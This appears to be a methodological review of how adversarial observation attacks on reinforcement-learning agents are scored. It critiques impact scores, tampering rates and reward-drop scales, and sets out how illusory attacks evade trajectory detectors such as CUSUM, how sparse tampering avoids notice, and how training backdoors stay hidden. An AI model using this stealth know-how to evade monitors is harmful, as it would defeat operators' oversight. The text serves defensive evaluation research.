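Combined scores aren't always this sensitive. *StoreBench* (2026) ranks seven language models on running an online store, with weights of 0.7 for business results, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity. Doubling the weight on reliability and lowering the weight on business results to compensate made Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap fifth and sixth place, but didn't change the other five models' ranks.

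Most of this stability arises because some models beat others on both business results and reliability. The published averages imply that the top four models rank in the same order on both measures, while continuity is almost equal for all seven. Of the two models that switched places, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on business results and GPT-5.6 Sol was more reliable, so neither was better on both.

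Larger leaderboards have more close contests. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) tried 10,000 sets of random weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks for 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models reached first place. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top model changed in only 12% of trials.

Attacks are a harder case because more tampering usually brings more failures, so an attack that does well on one measure tends to do badly on the other. Sha and Zhao prove that if two measures have correlation ρ, no weighted sum of them with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both.

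Across the seven levels of hallucination noise in Cookie World, the correlation between failure rate and restraint (the share of labels left alone) is about −0.993, which gives a limit of 0.06. A weighted sum can therefore follow either one but not both. The theorem doesn't cover the Impact Score, which isn't a weighted sum, but the peak in the noise table moves for the same reason.

### When a reversal is justified

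A combined score can be defended on the grounds that it is meant to produce reversals. If it always ranked attacks by failure rate, there would be no reason to include tampering. An attacker who pays for each alteration, or risks discovery with each one, may reasonably prefer an attack that fails more often if it needs fewer alterations.

In the Keys World pair, the more destructive attack hides every occurrence, which takes about 320 deletions in each 500-step episode. The sparing attack needs about one deletion per failure. Switching to the destructive attack takes roughly 950 more deletions for each additional failed episode, so a score that penalizes deletions heavily enough ranks the sparing attack higher.

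The argument from detection is also strong for this pair, and it doesn't depend on the exact shape of Nodari's formula. If the sparing attack almost always escapes notice, it causes an undetected failure in about 66% of episodes. The attack that hides every occurrence can beat that only if a defender misses it more than 66% of the time. Since it alters nearly two thirds of the labels, anyone who monitors them should be able to miss it less often than that.

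For the fragile Cookie World pair, the same argument gives no clear answer. Hiding every occurrence is the better attack if its chance of escaping notice is more than 82% of the chance for the 50% triggered rule. That depends on whether 89% tampering is much easier to notice than 75%, and a defender who catches one might well catch the other.

According to the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), it is possible in principle to combine several objectives into one number in advance when the user's preferences are known exactly, but not when nobody can state them explicitly. An attacker with a known price per deletion could therefore combine the rates in advance, but a reader of the thesis couldn't, because they don't know what sort of monitoring a future victim will have.

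The defence fails when tampering has no downside, as when the random noise represents a faulty environment rather than an attacker. Nodari also allows this reading. In that case, 50% noise is worse for the Cookie World agents than 30% noise, and the peak at 30% has no practical meaning.

The combined score also fails for a defender who wants to know the worst that could happen. An operator whose agent controls something dangerous may care about an attack that always succeeds even if it is easy to notice, particularly when the damage comes before anyone can respond.

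A combined score does not need an objectively correct weight. The OECD handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements" and accepts them as long as the process is transparent. It also recommends testing different plausible weights. Nodari is open about the assumption behind α but uses only one value.

*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) adds that when rankings are sensitive, developers should ask whether a single score is justified and publish the separate figures beside it. Nodari publishes both rates for every targeted attack, so readers who disagree with an α of 0.5 can re-rank the attacks with another value.

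## Does the tampering rate show how easily an attack is noticed?

The Impact Score and the Deep-Attack score both penalise tampering on the theory that a defender notices heavy tampering more easily. Neither Nodari nor Li and colleagues tested this with a detector.

Nodari calls the tampering rate "an estimate for the level of detectability". The penalty is based on an assumed 50% chance of detection at 20% tampering. Nodari also argues that very high tampering rates would be impractical against any victim who makes some effort to look for an attacker. That is reasonable, but we can't infer from it whether 10% tampering is much easier to notice than 5%.

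Li and colleagues cite the 2020 paper by Sun and colleagues for the claim that an anomaly detector will struggle if the attacker interferes rarely enough. Sun and colleagues say in their introduction that an agent can easily detect and correct crafted inputs when there are too many, but they give no measurement or source there.

The intuition is still sensible, because each altered observation is another chance for the attack to be noticed. Suppose a detector checks each observation separately and catches 1% of the altered ones. The chance that it detects an attack with *k* alterations is then 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which depends on the number of alterations, not on their share of the episode. A 20% tampering rate means about 7 alterations in a normal Cookie World episode and 100 in one that runs to the time limit. The detector would catch the first attack 7% of the time and the second 63%.

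Some alterations are also much easier to notice than others. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) discusses attacks that corrupt an agent's training data. Earlier attacks of this kind inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 into the game Q\*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. A rule that flags any reward outside that range can detect such an attack from a single inserted reward, with no false alarms.

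Nodari's event-blinding attacks seem to have a similar weakness. Every genuine output of the labelling function names the room the agent is in. These attacks delete the label for an otherwise empty room, which leaves an output with no labels at all. A defender who checked for a room label would catch the first alteration, whether the attacker made one or 500. (If the labelling function sometimes dropped labels by itself, this check would also raise false alarms.)

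### Small changes and plausible sequences

Research on images usually counts an attack as stealthy if it changes each pixel only slightly. Sun and colleagues also want the attack to alter few steps. But a sequence of slightly altered observations can still look wrong as a whole, for example if a pole seems to move in a way that physics doesn't allow.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore compare whole trajectories, meaning the sequences of observations and actions that the victim experiences. If *P* is the distribution of trajectories without an attack and *Q* is the distribution under attack, their measure of detectability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

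KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = average over *P* of log(*P*(trajectory) / *Q*(trajectory))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. A detector that sees only the trajectories then can't do better than guessing, however many observations the attacker altered. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

They illustrate this with a one-step task that starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise. The victim sees the state and chooses an action, earning 1 on average. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim now sees A two thirds of the time. Another attacker always misreports A and misreports B half the time. This reduces the average return to 1/6, but the victim still sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack.

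The second attacker alters two thirds of the observations without leaving any statistical trace. A hypothetical third attacker, not in the paper, misreports A every time and never alters B. It alters only a third of the observations, but a defender can notice it because the victim never sees A. Without an attack, ten episodes in a row with no A would happen less than 2% of the time.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an actual detector on four simulated control tasks. It learns what normal trajectories look like and gives each step an anomaly score. A rule called CUSUM keeps a running total of the excess over the normal level and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. They set the rule to give false alarms in about 3% of unattacked episodes. These are the shares of episodes it flagged:

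| Task | No attack | Conventional attack, small changes | Conventional attack, larger changes | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 76.3% | 100% | 3.0% |
| CartPole | 3.2% | 80.5% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 100% | 100% | 2.9% |

All these attackers can alter every observation, so their tampering rates would be close to 100%. The Impact Score's formula would then imply an 89% chance of detection for each, but the measured detection rates range from about 3%, no better than the false-alarm rate, to 100%. The size of the changes doesn't reliably predict detection either, because the perfect illusory attacks make the largest changes. Detection also depends on the task. With the same limit on the size of the changes, the detector caught the conventional attack in 76% of Pendulum episodes and all HalfCheetah episodes.

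A low detection rate may reflect the detector's limits more than the attack's subtlety. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers to keep the divergence small rather than zero. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the episodes these attackers targeted but 3.1% of unattacked ones. With 1,000 episodes in each test, that gap is too large to be chance, so the attacked episodes must differ from normal ones. A detector that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might have caught some of them.

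People were less reliable detectors. Ten graduate students watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum and said whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. They rejected 81% of the videos with a conventional attack, but also 34% of the normal ones. They rejected 32% of the videos with a trained illusory attack. Ten participants are too few to rule out a modest difference between the last two rates.

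Later papers don't always keep the definition. *CIVA* (2026) describes the illusory attack as one that keeps each altered frame close to a prediction of the clean frame. This compares images, whereas the original definition compares distributions of trajectories. A perfect illusory attack could score badly on this distance because its frames can be far from the clean ones.

### When failure is the warning

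A defender can also watch the agent's results instead of its observations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate cost, such as collisions, below a limit. They call an attack effective if it raises the cost and stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward.

Liu and colleagues reason that operators can easily monitor speed or distance to the goal, but may not see a safety problem until the crash. For example, operators would find it abnormal if a self-driving car didn't arrive on time, but may not if it arrived early. Liu and colleagues therefore made the definition one-sided, though they accept that a stricter version could count any change in reward.

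Rathbun and colleagues use a related definition of stealth for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as a pattern in the image. They call an attack stealthy if the agent's expected return stays close to that of a clean agent whenever the trigger is absent. This definition concerns whether the developer notices anything before deployment, not how conspicuous the agent is once the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues note that the most relevant definition of stealth varies with the application.

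These definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same attack. The table compares Nodari's highest-scoring attack with Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect illusory attack on CartPole:

| Is the attack hard to notice, judging by... | Keys World, edge-blinding, triggered run, 30% | CartPole, perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering rate | Yes, 0.13% | No, about 100% |
| Trajectories | No, if episode length counts | Yes, if episode length doesn't count |
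| Reward | No, success falls from 100% to 33.6% | No, return falls from 500 to 30 |

The CartPole task gives one point for each step the pole stays up, and the attacked episodes ended after about 30 steps instead of 500. The detector still flagged only 3.1% of them, because the observations looked normal until the pole fell. Anyone tracking episode length would have noticed the problem, but only after the pole had fallen.

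When event-blinding altered every label in Keys World, the ordinary agent stayed in the hallway for all 500 steps instead of finishing in about 65. A defender could notice this attack without counting altered labels, by seeing that the labelling function kept giving the same output, that the agent never left the hallway, or that the episode had run far too long.

The last check also works against the sparing attack, which alters about one label in 770. Every failure it causes is a timeout, and the agent never timed out without an attack. If each episode independently has a two-thirds chance of failing, a defender has a 96% chance of seeing at least one timeout within three episodes.

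The same point follows from the divergence. Suppose a victim never fails without an attack, the attack makes a share *f* of its episodes fail, and the failures are visible in the trajectory. Sorting trajectories into failures and successes can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between full trajectories is at least −ln(1 − *f*). This bound is 1.09 for the sparing attack and infinite for any attack that makes every episode fail.

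The Impact Score treats failure purely as a gain for the attacker. If its square is read as the chance of an unnoticed failure, the formula also assumes that failure and detection are independent. The correct product is

chance of an unnoticed failure = failure rate × chance of going unnoticed *in the episodes that fail*

If timeouts trigger an alarm, the second factor is zero for every attack in Cookie World and Keys World, because agents there can fail only by running out of time. The squared score for the sparing attack is 66%.

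That comparison slightly undervalues the score, because an alarm at step 500 comes too late for the episode in question. Later detection may not matter if the attacker needs only one failure, but it matters a great deal if the attacker needs the agent to keep failing for weeks. Anyone defining a detection rate therefore has to specify whether the alarm must come before the damage.

Some failures are harder to notice. With hallucination noise in half the outputs, the Symbol World agents that collected a wrong symbol took about as long as those that succeeded (22.6 steps against 22.3), so only someone who knew the instruction would notice the mistake.

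### Measuring detection instead

Researchers could measure the share of attacked episodes that a particular detector flags at each tampering rate in each environment, and use the resulting curve instead of the assumed penalty. The curve should start at a tampering rate of zero, where it gives the false-alarm rate.

Detection results need to include the detector's name and settings. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, specifies a CUSUM rule with a drift of 1.5 and a threshold of 3. With a lower threshold, the same detector would catch more attacks and raise more false alarms.

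A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two detectors and defines the detection rate as the share of altered inputs that a detector flags, so a detector that flags every input would score 100%. It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is measured per episode or per step. A rate of 3% per episode may be tolerable, but 3% per step would cause at least one false alarm in about two thirds of normal 36-step episodes if the errors were independent.

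*AgentShield* (2026), which describes a detector for language-model agents, properly reports the false-alarm rate with a 95% confidence interval, based on 485 runs without an attack (97 tasks, five times each). None of Nodari's 1,000 Keys World episodes without an attack timed out. The same method therefore puts the false-alarm rate of a timeout alarm below about 0.4% for that agent.

Here is a hypothetical example of what the curve would change. Attack X alters 5% of observations and causes 40% failures, while attack Y alters 20% and causes 80%. At α = 0.5 their Impact Scores are 0.57 and 0.64, so Y ranks first everywhere. Suppose that one detector, with a 3% false-alarm rate per episode in both environments, gives these results:

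| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes flagged under X | 10% | 60% |
| Episodes flagged under Y | 35% | 95% |
| Unnoticed failures under X, if independent | 36% | 16% |
| Unnoticed failures under Y, if independent | 52% | 4% |

Y is better for the attacker in Environment 1, and X is better in Environment 2. No single value of α can produce both rankings, because each attack has the same tampering and failure rates in both environments.

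Even these figures assume that failure and detection are independent. In Environment 2, the share of unnoticed failures could be anywhere from 0% to 40% under X and from 0% to 5% under Y, depending on which episodes the detector flags. The averages can't show which attack is worse there, but counting the episodes that failed undetected would.

Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate a similar detection-adjusted score by setting the attacker's gain to zero in every episode that the detector flags. Conventional attacks then score close to zero, although their unadjusted scores are higher than those of the illusory attacks. Because they adjust each episode separately, the calculation doesn't require α or an assumption of independence.

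One curve per environment may not be enough, since attacks with the same tampering rate can differ so much. A curve measured with random noise could be badly wrong for a targeted attack. Random noise would still be an easy place to start, because Nodari already ran it at seven levels, and running a detector on those episodes would have given seven points on the curve.

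## Can scores from different environments and agents be compared?

A measured detection curve would determine how much tampering should count against an attack in one environment, but not how to compare harm across environments or agents. A lost point of reward or a failed episode can mean different things in two tasks, or even for two agents trained on the same task.

### Two scales for lost reward

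Li and colleagues subtract the return under attack from the highest possible return, then divide by the range of possible returns. Guo and colleagues divide the drop from the clean return by the absolute value of the clean return plus 1. The two methods can give different scores for the same attack. In Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21, if a victim that normally scores 20 loses every point under attack and ends at −21, the first method gives (21 + 21) / 42, or 1.0, and the second gives (20 + 21) / (20 + 1), or 1.95.

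On the second scale, a weaker player can have an even larger drop. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, reports an average Pong return of 20 after 200 million steps but −4 after 400,000. A total collapse lowers the less-trained agent's return by only 17 points instead of 41, but its scaled drop is 17 / 5, or 3.4.

The scales also disagree about Nodari's tasks:

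| Effect of the attack | Li and colleagues' scale | Guo and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, return falls from 20 to −21 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Pong, return falls from −4 to −21 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| Cookie World, every episode times out | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Symbol World, every episode times out | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Symbol World, every episode ends with a wrong symbol | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Cookie World drop is 0.50 because Guo and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The added 1 has little effect when returns are in the hundreds, but it halves the drop in a task where success earns one point. If the cookie were worth 100 points, the same failures would give a drop of 0.99.

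Li and colleagues' scale doesn't have this problem, but it needs a highest possible return, and many games have no obvious one. Their Seaquest victim averaged 1,177.5 points, while the human record is 999,999. With the record as the upper limit, an attack that removed all the victim's points would change the result by about 0.001.

A drop on Guo and colleagues' scale is also ambiguous without the clean return. Their figure of 1.971 for Pong could mean a fall from 19.6 to −21, or one from −4 to about −14. The first is more likely, because the two competing searches reached 1.935 and 1.942, and such close results suggest that all three brought the return close to Pong's minimum of −21.

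### What a drop of zero can hide

No attack reduced the reward on Freeway, but the victim may have earned no reward there even without an attack. The same may be true of pendulum swing-up, the only other task where Guo and colleagues report a drop of 0.000 for every attack. They don't publish the clean return for any task.

*DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that an agent in Freeway earns a reward only when it gets all the way across a road. An agent that never crosses during training therefore can't learn that crossing is rewarded. The published DreamerV3 score is 0 after 400,000 steps and 34 after 200 million. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) repeated the 400,000-step training and also got 0. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average of 19 after 10 million steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 32. This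 wide interval suggests that some agents learned to cross and others never did.

Guo and colleagues use the same 26 games as Atari 100k, the benchmark with a short training period, so a clean return of 0 on Freeway seems likely. However, a Pong return of 19.6 is some evidence against this, because it would be very good for an agent with so little training.

Pendulum swing-up is easier to judge. DreamerV3's published score from images is 744. For a victim that good, a drop that rounds to 0.000 would mean losing less than 0.4 points while the attack changed 46% of its actions. It is far more plausible that this victim had never learned the task. (PPO, another training method in the same published comparison, scores 1 on it.)

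Dividing the loss by the gap between the clean return and a random policy's return would expose victims that do no better than random even without an attack. The result is undefined for these victims, so the researcher would have to leave the entry blank instead of reporting a zero. Leaving out the two tasks with such victims would raise WMAttack's average drop only from 1.034 to 1.075 on Atari and from 0.682 to 0.718 on the control tasks. The larger risk is that readers take the zeros as evidence that these two agents are immune.

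### How one game moves an average

WMAttack's average drop over 26 Atari games is 1.034. Private Eye, with a drop of 7.146, accounts for more than a quarter of the total. The drop is below 1 on 24 of the other 25 games and does not exceed 2 on any of them.

A drop that large probably reflects a small denominator. The published clean score for DreamerV3 on Private Eye is 3,238, but *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* reports a score of only 100 from repeating the training. A drop of 7.146 means the attacked victim finished on about −622 if the clean return was 100, or near −19,900 if it was 3,238. The first is easier to believe, and it is a loss of 722 points, or about 1% of the gap between a random policy's score and the average human score of 69,571.

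Averages over games often have this weakness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report that two agents scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which raised their averages over 55 games. They also found that dividing by a baseline agent's score, much as Guo and colleagues divide by the clean return, made the average on another benchmark depend heavily on a few tasks. For that benchmark, they recommend scaling by the estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

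For the average itself, they recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They apply it to individual training runs. Guo and colleagues publish one figure per game, so the version here covers the middle 14 games:

| Search | Mean drop | Mean without Private Eye | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.802 |
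| Claudini-style | 0.497 | 0.418 | 0.371 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.446 | 0.413 | 0.307 | 0.324 |

WMAttack's drop is 2.1 times that of the Claudini-style search by the ordinary mean, 1.9 times without Private Eye, and 2.2 times by the median or the interquartile mean. Guo and colleagues are therefore right that outliers don't explain the advantage, but a typical drop is about 0.8, not 1.03.

The Claudini-style search's lead over random sampling is much less certain. Without Private Eye, the lead shrinks from 0.051 to 0.005. The search did better on 15 games and worse on 10, which could easily be luck.

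### Equal failure rates in different tasks

Failure rates are all on the same scale, from 0% to 100%, but they depend on how many extra steps the task allows. Nodari gave agents 500 steps in all three worlds, which is 14 times the normal length of an episode in Cookie World, 27 times in Symbol World and less than 8 times in Keys World. An attack that made every agent ten times slower would cause almost no failures in the first two worlds but would make a typical Keys World episode fail.

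Failures can also differ in kind. In Symbol World, hiding the label for an empty room caused only timeouts, whereas all failures under hallucination noise came from collecting the wrong symbol. An operator can usually restart an agent that got stuck, but it may be impossible to undo collecting the wrong object.

An agent can also succeed at some tasks by guessing. A Symbol World agent that ignored its instruction and picked one of the six symbols at random would still be right in 22% of episodes, if all nine instructions are equally likely. (Three of the instructions accept the symbol from either room.) Hiding the instruction from an agent that guesses this way can therefore make it fail in at most 78% of episodes. To cause more failures, the attacker has to mislead the agent or stop it from choosing a symbol.

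The structure of the task can make the highest possible score much lower. Edge-blinding in Symbol World could affect only one goal in nine, or about 11% of episodes, and it ruined nearly all of those. Within those episodes it was as effective as deleting every "button pressed" label in Cookie World, but its Impact Score was 0.1380, compared with 0.4051 for the Cookie World attack.

The tampering rate in Symbol World adds to the gap. Nodari defines the rate as an average over episodes, so if there is anything to block in only one episode in nine, it should be no more than about 12%. The published figure is 73.17%. Pooling all the steps would explain the higher figure, because the failed episodes are so long that they contain about 78% of the steps. With a tampering rate of 11%, the Impact Score would be about 0.28, twice the published value.

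Agents may also fail without any attack, as the original ten ordinary Keys World agents did in about 70% of episodes. The Impact Score doesn't subtract those failures, so an attack that had no effect on these agents would have scored √0.70, or 0.84, which is higher than any real attack in the thesis. Nodari avoided this by discarding nine of the ten agents, but that created a different problem.

### The highest score rests on one agent

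The remaining agent produced both the top Impact Score and the eight identical failure rates of 66.40%. The comparable attacks on the ten shaped agents caused failures in 1.46% to 4.34% of episodes.

Reward shaping may explain the difference, but the Keys World results cannot establish this because the training method and the sample size changed together. One ordinary agent may have had an unusual weakness that most others trained in the same way would not share. Nodari's results from Cookie World, with ten agents in each group, show that reward shaping can have an effect of this size. Hiding the first run of empty-room labels there caused a failure rate of 70% among ordinary agents and 0.5% among shaped ones, but that was a different attack on a different task.

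Nodari publishes only the averages, so the shaped group could include an agent with a similar weakness. An average of 4.34% over ten agents could mean that each fails occasionally, or that one fails in 43% of episodes and the rest never do.

Running more episodes wouldn't show how much agents differ. A thousand episodes estimate only this agent's failure rate, to within about three percentage points. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, to estimate how often a newly trained agent would reach a given standard. When all 50 of its agents reach it, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. When only one agent is tested and it is vulnerable, the same method gives 21% to 100% for the share of agents that are vulnerable. That interval also assumes the agent was chosen at random, but Nodari kept this one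 because it was the only one of the ten with a good policy.

The attack may also not have caused all the failures. If Nodari's software pooled the steps from all episodes in Keys World too, a tampering rate of 0.13% means about 0.46 deletions per episode, fewer than the 0.66 failures per episode. Some episodes would then have failed without a deletion, which would help explain why eight attacks with different targets and timing had identical failure rates. On the other hand, the same agent succeeded in all 1,000 episodes when tested without an attack, and if the rate is a true average over episodes, one deletion per failed episode fits the figures well. A log of which episodes contained a deletion would show whether any failed without one.

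### A score of averages or an average of scores

Nodari averages the failure and tampering rates over all the agents in a group, then puts the averages into the formula. Scoring each agent first and then averaging the scores gives a different answer.

At a fixed tampering rate, a score computed from agents' average failure rate is never lower than the average of their individual scores, and the gap grows as their failure rates become less alike. For example, if an attack with practically no tampering makes one agent always fail and another never fail, their average failure rate is 50%, which gives a score of √0.5, or 0.71. Their individual scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.50. The gap arises because the square root gives a 50% failure rate 71% of the maximum score. If both agents failed half the time, both methods would give 0.71.

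This could change one of the rankings in the thesis. Suppose, as the round percentages suggest, that hiding every empty-room label in Cookie World trapped eight of the ten ordinary agents in every episode, and that hiding only the first run trapped seven. A trapped agent has a tampering rate of 100% and scores 0.333, while an agent that always escapes scores 0.

| Timing rule | Score of the averages (published) | Average of the scores (if agents are either always or never trapped) |
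|---|---|---|
| Every occurrence | 0.322 | 0.267 |
| First run only | 0.339 | 0.233 |

The first-run attack ranks ahead under the published order but behind when the individual scores are averaged, even though the formula, α and episodes are the same.

Both orders of averaging are valid. Averaging the agents' scores shows how an attack does against a typical agent, while computing one score from the averaged rates treats the group as one victim. But scores from papers that use different orders can't be compared fairly.

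### Agents as the unit of evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compared five learning algorithms on Atari 100k, training each one 100 times on every game. They then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have found. Papers in the field usually rely on three to ten runs, and the results from samples of that size varied enough to mislead. In one case, the published figures favoured the algorithm that was probably worse. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is blunter about results from a single training run: "Reporting one seed is not evaluation. It is an anecdote." (A seed is the number that starts the random choices in training, so each seed normally produces a different agent.)

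Attack papers have the same problem, because the victim agents are also trained. Li and colleagues average their results over three tests. Nodari uses ten agents per group, which is better, but his tables don't include intervals.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval. They draw a new group of agents at random from the ones tested, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated results form the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends using the bootstrap by default for most comparisons and also looking at the underlying distribution.

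Drawing agents rather than episodes can make the interval much wider. In Cookie World, ten agents with 1,000 episodes each failed 80% of the time when the attacker hid every empty-room label. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent gives an interval of about 79% to 81%. If eight of the agents always failed and two never did, drawing agents gives an interval of 50% to 100%.

A comparison between two attacks can be more precise than those intervals suggest, because the same agents faced both. Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference when separate intervals overlap. If hiding every occurrence traps exactly one more agent than hiding the first run, the difference in failure rates is 10 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval from 0 to 30. Because that interval includes 0, it is uncertain which attack has the higher failure rate.

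The bootstrap is unreliable when the sample is tiny or all the agents score the same. With one agent, every draw returns that agent and the interval has no width. The interval also has no width when all ten Cookie World agents fail in every episode, although a Wilson interval for the share of such agents would run from 72% to 100%. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found a milder form of the problem. On two of its tasks, the interval from three training runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first few runs happened to give similar results. On average, though, the half-width of the interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and improved little after that.

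The interquartile mean needs more care with attacks than with ordinary performance. *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, describes a method that ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median on one measure, because the interquartile mean trimmed the training runs in which it had collapsed. When evaluating an attack, such collapses are the result of interest. The interquartile mean of failure rates across ten agents is 0% if an attack always defeats two of them and never defeats the others, but 100% if it always defeats eight.

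Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles avoid this because they show the whole distribution. For an attack, the profile would plot the share of agents whose failure rate exceeds each level from 0% to 100%. Eight trapped agents and two unharmed ones would produce a flat line at 80%. Ten agents that each failed in 80% of episodes would produce a line that stays at 100% until the 80% failure level, then drops to zero. Both groups have the same average failure rate and, at equal tampering, the same published Impact Score.

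## What should a report of attack results contain?

Many of these problems would disappear if researchers published one line of data per episode, listing the agent, the attack, the episode's length, the number of observations altered, the outcome and the return. Nodari tested the ordinary Keys World agent under 34 attack settings, with 1,000 episodes each. The full record would be 34,000 lines, which fits in a spreadsheet, and readers could use it to calculate any rate or score.

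A paper still needs a summary, which should contain at least these six things:

1. What the attacker can see and change. An attacker who can read the victim's internal state has a large advantage over one who can't.
2. The counts behind each rate, such as altered observations out of all observations. Without them, readers can't tell whether short and long episodes carry equal weight.
3. The agent's results without an attack. Otherwise nobody can tell which failures the attack caused.
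4. The results of random tampering at the same rate, with the same kind of change. If random deletions do as much harm, choosing the targets gained the attacker nothing.
5. The failure rate and the reward drop, side by side. An attack can cause a few expensive failures or many cheap ones.
6. The numbers of agents and episodes, with intervals. A result from one agent may not hold for others.

A report should state the limits on the attacker that were actually used. Guo and colleagues list a search range of 2 to 20 for the largest change to a pixel, but their strongest attacks on six of the 26 Atari games used 22 or 26. They note that the exact values may vary with the hardware and the evaluation budget. They also say that all the search methods shared the same range, so the comparison between methods may be fair, but the listed range understates how much the attacker could change a pixel.

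Random tampering can greatly change how impressive an attack looks. In Keys World, the edge-blinding attack that hides every occurrence made every episode fail, but random deletions at 50% already caused 59.10% failures. If the trend from 40% to 50% continued, they would cause nearly 80% at the attack's own tampering rate of 63.93%. Most of the damage may therefore need no targeting at all. The sparing attack, which altered 0.13% of labels, caused 664 failures in 1,000 episodes, where random deletions at that rate would probably cause about one. (Both comparisons are extrapolations, because Nodari tested noise only between 1% and 50%.)

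The random baseline in Guo and colleagues' experiments uses randomly chosen attack settings but still optimises the changes to the image, so it doesn't show how much harm plain noise of the same size would do.

Researchers who search for strong attacks should also report how much effort each search took. Guo and colleagues gave all their searches the same evaluation budget, but WMAttack took 106 minutes on Atari while its two rivals took 73 and 77. On the control tasks it took about twice as long as either. Guo and colleagues also test candidate attacks briefly, then retest the most promising ones with more episodes. The retest matters because the best result among many candidates is usually partly due to luck. The published figure should come only from episodes that weren't used to choose the attack.

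### Failures plotted against tampering

The most informative display is a plot with the tampering rate on one axis and the failure rate on the other. These are the points for random noise against the ordinary Keys World agent:

| Tampering rate | Failures, blinding noise | Failures, hallucination noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80% | 1.40% |
| 5% | 4.60% | 8.70% |
| 10% | 10.30% | 18.50% |
| 20% | 20.30% | 31.80% |
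| 30% | 31.70% | 48.40% |
| 40% | 45.20% | 64.30% |
| 50% | 59.10% | 80.90% |

The hallucination curve is higher at every level, so hallucination noise is more harmful regardless of how much tampering matters. An attack without an adjustable level appears as a single point. The sparing edge-blinding attack would be far above both curves, at the left edge of the plot.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) scores attacks on image classifiers using whole curves of this kind. Papers on these attacks usually report the success rate at one fixed limit on the change to the image, or the median change needed to fool the classifier. Neither figure shows how well the attack works at other limits.

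For every image, Cinà and colleagues record the smallest change with which an attack fools the classifier. The curve then shows the share of images still classified correctly at each limit, and a stronger attack leaves less area under it. They also draw a curve for an imaginary best attack, using the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. The score compares the two areas:

score = (*A* × *L* − area under the attack's curve) / (*A* × *L* − area under the best curve)

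Here *A* is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and *L* is the smallest limit at which the best attack fools it on every image. A score of 1 means the attack always found the smallest known change, and 0 means it never succeeded within the limit. The final ranking uses the average score over several classifiers.

For an agent that never fails by itself, the formula reduces to the attack's average failure rate over the range of tampering, divided by the best attack's average. Between 0% and 50% tampering, the averages for the Keys World agent are 27% for blinding noise, 41% for hallucination noise and 66% for the sparing attack. Taking the best of the three at each rate gives 67%, so the scores are 0.41, 0.60 and 0.98. (This joins the tested noise levels with straight lines.)

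Such a score still weights the tampering rates, because it treats every rate in the range as equally important, and someone has to choose where the range ends. A defender who is sure to notice any attack above 10% tampering would not find an average that runs to 50% useful.

Another difficulty is that an attack on an agent may cause fewer failures with more tampering. Raising the limit on an image attack can't make it less effective, because a larger limit also permits all the smaller changes. In Symbol World, hiding the first run of empty-room labels altered 53.69% of labels and produced a failure rate of 39.52%, while the 30% triggered rule altered 83.42% and produced a failure rate of 31.63%. Episodes also involve chance, so there is no fixed smallest number of deletions that makes a given episode fail. Researchers therefore have to run the attack separately at each limit.

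Other parts of the method carry over easily to agents. Cinà and colleagues allow every attack 2,000 passes through the classifier per image, counted automatically. They limit passes rather than optimisation steps because some attacks use several passes per step. They also found that two versions of the same attack could perform very differently. One attack scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in another software library, which restarted the search five times instead of once and used up the allowance. A report on attacks against agents should name the code and settings used.

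### Failures at a fixed budget

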